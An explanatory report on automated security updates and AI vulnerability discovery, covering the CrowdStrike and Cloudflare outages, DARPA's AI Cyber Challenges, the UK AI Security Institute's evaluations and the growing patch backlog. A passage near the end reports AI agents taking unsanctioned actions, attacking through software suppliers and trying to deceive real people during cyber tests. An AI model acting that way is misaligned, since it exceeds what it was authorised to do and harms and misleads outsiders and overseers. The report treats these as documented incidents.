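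More than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed ones were repaired. If a quarter of the installations had crashed, about one in eight of those could still have been down after five days.

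Parametrix, a company that analyses technology outages for insurers, estimated that the crash caused $5.4 billion in direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that. Parametrix produced the estimate from a model within days of the crash and left out smaller companies and those based outside the United States. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, estimated its own loss at $500 million. Delta later sued CrowdStrike, so it had an interest in a high figure. CrowdStrike replied that other airlines had recovered much sooner.

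### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare uses a learned model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). The model judges a request by its traits, called features, and a file lists which ones to use. Software generates a new version of this file every few minutes and sends it to every server in the network. Nobody reviews each version, because Cloudflare wants to react quickly when bots change their behaviour.

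On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this file (Cloudflare, 2025). A query for the list of features then found the same features in a second place and returned duplicates. The servers' software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, though only about 60 were in use. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, but the version that reached the servers listed more than 200. The software could not handle a file over the limit, so it stopped working and visitors got error pages.

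| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites get the first errors |
| 11:32 | Staff start to investigate a storage service that is responding slowly |
| 13:05 | Staff route two services around the failing software, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an old version |
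| 14:24 | Staff stop the system from producing new files |
| 14:30 | Servers have the old file, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | The last services are back to normal |

Staff took two hours to identify the file, partly because the errors came and went. Engineers were changing the database one part at a time, and only the changed parts produced bad files. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again when a bad one did, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Staff suspected a large DDoS attack, which was reasonable because Cloudflare stops millions of them.

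Some of Cloudflare's customers were on an older version of its software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore blocked many human visitors.

Cloudflare's own security also slowed the repair. Access controls kept some staff from the tools they needed, according to *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published that December. The plan puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but the original timeline shows just over three hours between the first errors and the main recovery.

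### A kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its filter had to hold more of each request in memory to inspect it, and engineers were gradually releasing a change that allowed this. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so they switched it off using a system that updates every server within seconds.

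The engineers followed the usual procedure for the kill switch, which disables a single misbehaving rule. But they had never used it on a rule that starts another set of rules. The older version of Cloudflare's software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced. These didn't exist, so the software returned an error. Cloudflare (2025) says the bug had gone unnoticed for many years.

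The affected websites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and were down for 25 minutes. Automatic alerts within three minutes reached staff, who this time quickly suspected the right change.

### The decision that people had delegated

None of these outages began with an algorithm misjudging a threat. CrowdStrike's new pattern may have been very good at recognising attackers, but Falcon crashed before it could use it. In November, Cloudflare's model did not score some human visitors, so they got a score of zero and Cloudflare's customers blocked them. Microsoft Defender's deletion of shortcuts in 2023 was different, because its rule had mistaken harmless files for dangerous ones.

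The decision handed to software was whether to accept an update. A hospital's technical staff did not approve CrowdStrike's file before their computers installed it, and nobody at Cloudflare approved the oversized feature file. In the December case, a person decided to switch off the testing tool, and software only distributed that decision. In all three cases, the fault reached machines faster than anyone could have examined it.

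Requiring a person to approve each update probably would not have helped much. CrowdStrike's pattern matched the written definition, so to spot the fault a reviewer would have had to know that a different piece of code supplied one input too few. The quickest way to find the fault was to install the file on a real computer, because the computer would have crashed.

Both companies were more careful with programs than with data. CrowdStrike put each new version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests, but it sent out pattern files between versions without those tests. Cloudflare tried new software on its own employees' traffic first and then on a growing share of customers, but it applied changes to settings everywhere at once. A program can crash when it reads a list it wasn't written to handle, even though the list contains no instructions for a computer to run.

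### Releasing updates in stages

Knight Capital's faulty update missed one server, whereas CrowdStrike's reached almost every machine that was switched on. A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 10,000 computers and waited half an hour, it would probably have crashed about that many instead of 8.5 million.

The first group of machines to receive an update must be large enough to reveal a fault. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it won't appear in a group of 1,000. In a group of 10,000, it would almost always appear. CrowdStrike's fault would have been easy to find because it crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a named pipe.

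Engineers also have to choose the right thing to release in stages. In November Cloudflare was changing its database gradually, but it still sent each bad file that the database produced to the whole network. The gradual change made the fault harder to diagnose, because good and bad files alternated.

CrowdStrike says that by August 2024 it was releasing pattern files in stages, with a waiting period after each one, and that customers could choose where and when to install them. A hospital can now update its office laptops first and the computers in its operating theatres last. But if every customer waits a day to see whether anyone else's computers crash, nobody finds the fault until the day is over. A supplier can avoid this by choosing who gets the update first, but that group then bears the risk. Cloudflare starts with its own employees, followed by customers who use its free service.

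Cloudflare promised in December to introduce staged release for settings by the end of March 2026, and announced on 1 May that the work was complete (Cloudflare, 2026). A new system, Snapstone, now packages most internal changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and reverses a bad change automatically. Part of this work caused an outage on 20 February, through a change meant to replace a risky manual task with a safer automatic one (Cloudflare, 2026). The company says the finished measures would have prevented the November and December outages. That is plausible, since it designed them around those two faults, but it doesn't show how well they would work against a different one.

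### Checking files and failing safely

Software companies routinely check data from outside sources because an attacker may have written it. Cloudflare had trusted its feature file because its own systems produced it, but it now checks such files as it would outside data. CrowdStrike made a similar fix within a week of the crash, adding a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of a list. It also changed its tests to try every field with a specific value.

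Checking a file only helps if the software can respond sensibly when the file fails. Cloudflare's servers now keep using the last good file. If they have none, the company has decided for each service whether to "fail open", which lets traffic through unchecked, or "fail closed", which blocks it. Failing open is better for bot detection, because a few hours of extra bots harm most websites less than three hours offline. For a service that checks employees' passwords, failing open would be dangerous because it could let intruders in. During the November outage, Cloudflare's login service failed closed, so many people could not log in to work, but no intruder got in through the fault. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to look for inputs that crash a service's checks.

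Cloudflare has also prepared for faults it fails to prevent. It created backup ways for staff to reach 18 important services in an emergency, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026, much as Bainbridge advised.

### Moving security software out of the Windows core

Microsoft (2024) announced in November that it would let security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary programs do. This would limit the damage from a fault like CrowdStrike's even if nobody caught it in advance. Had Falcon been running outside the kernel, the fault would probably have crashed Falcon but not Windows. The computer would have been less well protected for a while, but its owner could still have used it and downloaded the fix.

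Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says a few suppliers were due to receive a test version of the platform in July 2025. Microsoft's *What's next* reports that the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Windows itself now monitors events, such as a program changing a file, and passes them to the security product, which can request that Windows block the action.

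Most security products do not use the platform yet. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* gives the schedule for eight of them. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint plan to support it by the end of 2026, CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027, and the others by mid-2027. Microsoft Defender will at first offer only a preview. CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to the protection it already runs in the kernel, and Microsoft has not banned security software from the kernel, so a fault in the part of Falcon that stays there could still crash a computer.

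CrowdStrike has a serious reason for staying in the kernel. Malicious software that gets into the kernel, or starts before the security program, can hide from that program or switch it off. In 2024 the company said that Windows still needed a lot of work before a strong security product could do without the kernel entirely. The first version of Microsoft's platform covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows stores its settings) and the system's internal objects.

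Microsoft has also automated the repair that people had to do by hand in 2024. With quick machine recovery, a computer that cannot start connects to Microsoft from its recovery mode and installs a fix. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Updates Windows 11 with Faster Recovery, Redesigned Restart Screen* (2025) reports that the feature requires a version of Windows 11 from July 2025 or later. Microsoft leaves it off on the Pro and Enterprise editions until an administrator turns it on. This leaves control with companies that want it, but a business that has never thought about the feature would still have to repair its computers by hand.

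### Whether slower updates leave machines exposed

Security companies have a good argument for releasing updates quickly. While an update is in the first stage of its rollout, every other machine lacks its protection, and attackers may already be using the method it detects. In a simple model, let *p* be the chance that an update is faulty and *K* the cost of a crashed machine. Let *a* be the hourly chance that an attack the update would have stopped gets into a given machine, and *L* the cost of the damage. If staging prevents almost all the crashes and delays the update by *t* hours, staging is worthwhile when *pK* is greater than *atL*.

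Suppose that one update in 10,000 is faulty, a crash costs $600 per machine and a successful attack costs $50,000. Sending the update everywhere at once then has an expected cost of 6 cents per machine. The expected cost of waiting an hour depends on *a*, the chance that a machine is successfully attacked in that hour. If *a* is one in 10 million, waiting costs half a cent per machine, so the company should wait. If *a* is one in 100,000, waiting costs 50 cents, so the company should send the update immediately. The two costs are equal when *a* is about one in 830,000, which for a supplier with a million machines means slightly more than one successful attack every hour.

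Some attacks spread that fast, so a supplier needs a way to skip the stages in an emergency. But most updates are not emergencies, and neither Cloudflare outage began with an emergency update. In December, the urgent change, which protected React users, was going out gradually without trouble. A second change, which only switched off an internal tool and could have waited all week, broke the network. Cloudflare concluded in its plan that changing the whole network at once is often useful but "rarely necessary".

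A delay of an hour is also short compared with other delays in delivering updates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that since late May 2026 Microsoft has been separating updates to Defender's detection and response software from the monthly Windows updates. An improvement that might have waited weeks for the next monthly release can now go out on its own, and even a full day of staging is short compared with that wait.

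Pressure to release security fixes quickly is still growing. AI now helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, and Microsoft expects to include more fixes in each release, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery*. Each additional fix could introduce a fault. Windows can reverse a single bad change without removing the rest of an update, which makes quick releases less risky as long as the computer can still start.

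### Many customers with the same supplier

The CrowdStrike crash affected fewer than one in 100 Windows machines, yet it stopped flights and disrupted hospitals, because many companies that provide essential services had chosen the same product. Their choice made sense, because a supplier with many customers sees more attacks and can use what it learns from one customer to protect the others.

In a hypothetical town with two hospitals, each hospital's security supplier has a failure on one day in 1,000. If the hospitals share a supplier, both are down on one day in 1,000, and ambulances have nowhere to go. If they use different suppliers that fail independently, both are down on one day in a million. Each hospital's own computers fail equally often in either case, so neither hospital gains much by paying more for a different supplier, although the town, which does not choose the software,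 would benefit.

Companies can keep a second supplier ready, but switching during an outage is difficult. In November 2025, many of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that was also down. Customers who managed to route their traffic around Cloudflare probably lost its protection against attacks. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, listed questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who had approved their emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

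With Microsoft's new platform, security companies will write less code that can crash Windows, but more of their products will depend on the same Microsoft component to monitor activity on a computer. A bug in that component could disable monitoring in several competing products at once, so customers who bought two as a safeguard could lose monitoring from both.

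## AI systems that find and repair software flaws

A patch changes a program to remove a flaw that lets attackers in, whereas a detection rule, like the one CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, only helps security software recognise an attack. Finding flaws and writing patches used to be slow work for experts. In 2016 automatic systems did both in a public contest, and ten years later AI models find flaws much faster than people repair them.

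### Machines against machines

In August 2016 seven computer systems spent almost ten hours in Las Vegas attacking one another's software and repairing their own. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had planted flaws in programs that nobody had analysed before. According to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the systems had to find and patch flaws within seconds. By contrast, analysts estimated that ordinary flaws went unrepaired for ten months on average.

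The winner, Mayhem, earned the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure $2 million, although it crashed and did nothing for most of the last part of the contest, TechBeacon reports. The systems made patches without human approval, so these decisions were delegated, but a bad patch could only lose a team points. The programs were also much simpler than commercial software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), in which the winners of DARPA's next contest describe their system, calls the 2016 event a proof of concept on a "contrived computer architecture".

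### The 2025 final

For its AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), DARPA switched to real open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of projects such as curl, a tool for transferring data, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that language models could not have seen them in training. The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use. The rules prohibited human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second.

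A system earned one or two points for proving that a flaw existed and three to six for a working patch, since a patch saves developers more work. Slow submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's total. DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) give the combined results of all teams:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
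|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found by chance | 1 | 18 |

DARPA's article says teams patched 68% of the flaws they had identified, but the 43 they patched are 68% of all 63 flaws. Teams found 54 flaws and patched 80% of those. Part of the improvement since the semifinal came from rule changes. In the 2024 semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself, while in the final, organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs.

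The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, meaning one successful submission, such as a proof, a patch or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. A single team would probably pay less per flaw, because several systems often repaired the same one. These figures exclude two years of engineers' salaries.

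In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the contest using the organisers' records. Many of these researchers competed in it, several for Team Atlanta, which won $4 million with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. The researchers attribute most of that gap to reliability. Preparing Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled the systems that finished second and third. Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard, and a system that applied standard techniques without breaking down could have reached the top three.

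The real flaws are better evidence that the systems were useful, because nobody had created those flaws for the contest. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 of them in ten projects, and the systems had patched 12 of the 25. DARPA then offered the finalists bonus prizes for working with maintainers of important software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

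### Search, confirm, patch, test

Suppose a program displays photos with captions, and each file records the length of its caption. If a file lists 500 characters but holds only 50, and the program doesn't check the number, it reads past the end of the caption into whatever comes next in memory. Falcon had a similar flaw and tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20.

The usual way to search for such flaws is fuzzing, in which software repeatedly runs a program with altered inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't require any understanding of the program, but it can waste many runs on inputs the program rejects. If the program accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte code, a random file passes that check about once in 4.3 billion tries. A language model can read the program, work out which format it requires and write a valid file.

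Zhang and colleagues found in their own tests that fuzzing alone detected 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs tend to have more complicated formats. Six of the seven contest systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

To confirm a suspected flaw, the system must produce an input that triggers it. This removes most of the guesswork that makes security alerts unreliable, because the program either crashes or doesn't. A crash does not show whether an attacker could exploit it.

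A language model then gets the crash report and the relevant code, and writes a patch. The system rebuilds the program and reruns the input that triggered the crash. Most systems also run the project's own tests to check that the program still works normally, and two briefly fuzz the patched program. If a test fails, the model gets the result and tries again.

### Patches that pass every test

A patch that made the photo program ignore all captions would stop the crash. It would also pass the project's tests if none of them involved captions.

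Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general coding agents and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts found that 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code, a commercial agent, were wrong (38%), as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler research agent (46%). Some of the wrong patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions but did not fix its cause. Another prevented a crash but gave the edges of an image the wrong colours.

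The more accurate contest systems got 16–21% of their patches wrong. They tested each patch on several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzzed the patched code or had a language model criticise the patch. One team submitted no wrong patches, probably because it discarded any that looked doubtful. Two others got fewer than a third right, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks.

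At an error rate of 20%, a project that accepted 50 patches a year because they passed its tests would release ten incorrect ones. The two coding agents used language models from 2025, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. But tests detect only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to notice.

### What the strongest models can do

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, began using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic says the model found one flaw in code that automatic tests had run five million times without catching it. Software companies have also used such models on their own products. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Palo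 Alto Networks, a security company, listed 26 publicly recorded flaws in its May update instead of the usual handful, and AI models had found most of the underlying problems.

The best independent evidence of these models' abilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. It measures how long a cyber task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since far exceeded even the faster trend, according to an AISI post quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

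AISI also lets models attack simulated company networks. Mythos Preview could not complete a simulation of an industrial plant, although AISI points out that it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial ones. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a long attack on a simulated company, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos completed all of AISI's simulations.

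These networks have no staff defending them, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results do not show that a model could attack a well-defended bank undetected. They also provide little evidence about repair. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws, but they must then fix each one without breaking anything.

### Why developers restrict access

A model that can find software flaws for a program's owner could also find them for an attacker. AISI considers this ability a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so developers can't easily leave it out while keeping those other skills. Developers have instead restricted access. The Decoder reports that Mythos was available to only about 50 companies when it launched in April 2026. Other models refuse harmful requests, but the Bank of England says such safeguards are not fully reliable.

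Restrictions give defenders a head start of uncertain length. The Bank expects attackers to find ways around them, for example by taking over an approved customer's account or stealing a model. It also cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. In 2025 AISI put that lag in cyber tasks at six to ten months. AISI cautions that its newer figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

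Tests of these abilities have affected outsiders, as when experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. On 4 August 2026 AISI reported that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out unsanctioned activity and tried to deceive real people in organisations during one of its cyber tests, according to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026). In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, made unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models, though only in simulations. AISI announced on 1 October that it had changed the security of its tests and that more work remained. An agent told to break into one system may go on to attack others, so testers and companies that let agents search their own software for flaws need barriers that do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

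### Thousands of reports and few repairs

Each open-source project has maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes go into it. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to them privately, so that they can repair the software before attackers learn of the problem. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
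| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a flaw as real even if the maintainer would never repair it, for example because the code rarely runs. Most reports went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

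Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the 5,087 reports and patched 12%. In May, they had patched about 6% of 1,596, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), which cites a study by the security company Tuskira. Repairs rose from about one and a half a day in the spring to roughly three a day since then, but more than 20 new reports still arrived each day, so the number of unrepaired flaws grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, which would make the true backlog smaller. Others asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

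Anthropic is only one source of reports. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70, according to *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an article by one of its staff in Infosecurity Magazine. Just over 400 reports in a year led to 43 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The other nine in ten each took about as much expert time, and sometimes more, because showing that nobody can exploit a bug is often harder than showing that somebody can. If each report takes six hours, nine a month would take about a third of one engineer's time, and 70 would need two to three engineers.

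At first the problem was mostly worthless reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, ended the project's cash rewards for reports early in 2026 after receiving many that described functions and crashes that did not exist. By October the reports were good, but there were still too many. In his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) calls them easy to generate, hard to process and rarely accompanied by a fix. Many are also duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, complained that different people were finding the same things with the same tools (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026).

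Some organisations now expect more work from people who report software flaws. GitHub, which hosts software projects, requires a working demonstration with any report about its own products. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October and will reconsider in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. In a pilot with Microsoft, GitHub reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe the pilot in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, whose title states their conclusion.

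Stenberg's experience suggests that AI-written patches alone would not help maintainers much. He says that working out whether a report describes a real security problem takes hours to days, while the repair is usually quick. A patch spares the maintainer only the quicker task, and she must then check that it is correct. It would help most if it came with a demonstration of the flaw and a new test that failed before the repair and passed after it.

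### Who decides that a patch goes live

In DARPA's contests a patch counted as soon as it passed the organisers' checks, but a patch for real open-source software needs several people's consent. A maintainer accepts it into the project's main code, and somebody then includes it in a version that users can download. Companies that have built the project into their own products must update those too. Finally, each customer decides when to install the update, unless its computers are set to install updates automatically.

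A patch can stall at any point before it reaches users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Anyone can see the fix and infer the flaw from it, while users of that version remain exposed. Such gaps, once very hard to find, are now easy to find. A flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing tool, can spread to 18 or more other packages, each of which needs its own update.

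Tuskira, which sells security software, estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a working fix on a company's machines. It calls the figure a structural estimate, so it is rough, but it is close to the four to eight months by which open models trail the best closed ones. If that lag is six months and a repair takes five, companies can be ready for an open model of similar ability only if someone reports the flaw within a month of the closed model's release.

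That is a strong reason to let software approve more patches, though it applies better to some steps than to others. A company can let software install a patch in stages and reverse it if something breaks, much as Cloudflare now does with its settings. A maintainer's approval is harder to replace because she is often the only person who knows why a line of code exists. Her mistake reaches every user of the project and can't be undone with a click, as the automatic containment of one laptop can.

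### Hurried patches in finance

The Bank of England worries about patches as well as attacks. Its July report considers three scenarios, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers, large firms cope but shared suppliers fail, or the backlog of known flaws rises sharply. In all three, financial firms have to patch substantially more often and more quickly, and the Bank expects more errors and disruption as a result. Some fixes cause outages even in the best case, and in the worst case firms may have to install patches before anyone has tested them properly. Many firms also rely on the same suppliers, so one bad patch could interrupt payments or trading at several firms at once.

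Testing is slow because a repair can alter a program's timing or add a stricter check that rejects data the program used to accept. According to Tuskira, testing usually takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages, and longer for encryption and regulated systems.

Suppose a bank receives 200 patches a month. One in 500 causes an outage if the bank tests it fully, and one in 100 if it hurries. If the bank fully tests them all, it has an outage about every eleven weeks, but serious flaws stay open for weeks. If it hurries them all, it has two outages a month. If it hurries only the ten most urgent patches and fully tests the other 190, it has an outage about every nine weeks.

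Tuskira suggests choosing those ten by asking whether the flawed code actually runs in the company's systems, who can reach it, whether anyone seems to be attacking it and whether another defence already blocks the attack. Software can work out much of this from records the bank already keeps. It will sometimes be wrong, so the bank could have staff check a random sample of postponed patches, as with emails that an AI agent has cleared. In a joint statement in May 2026, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury left firms to decide how much to automate. They asked firms to assess and repair flaws faster and in greater numbers, with automation "where appropriate", and to control the risks of doing so.
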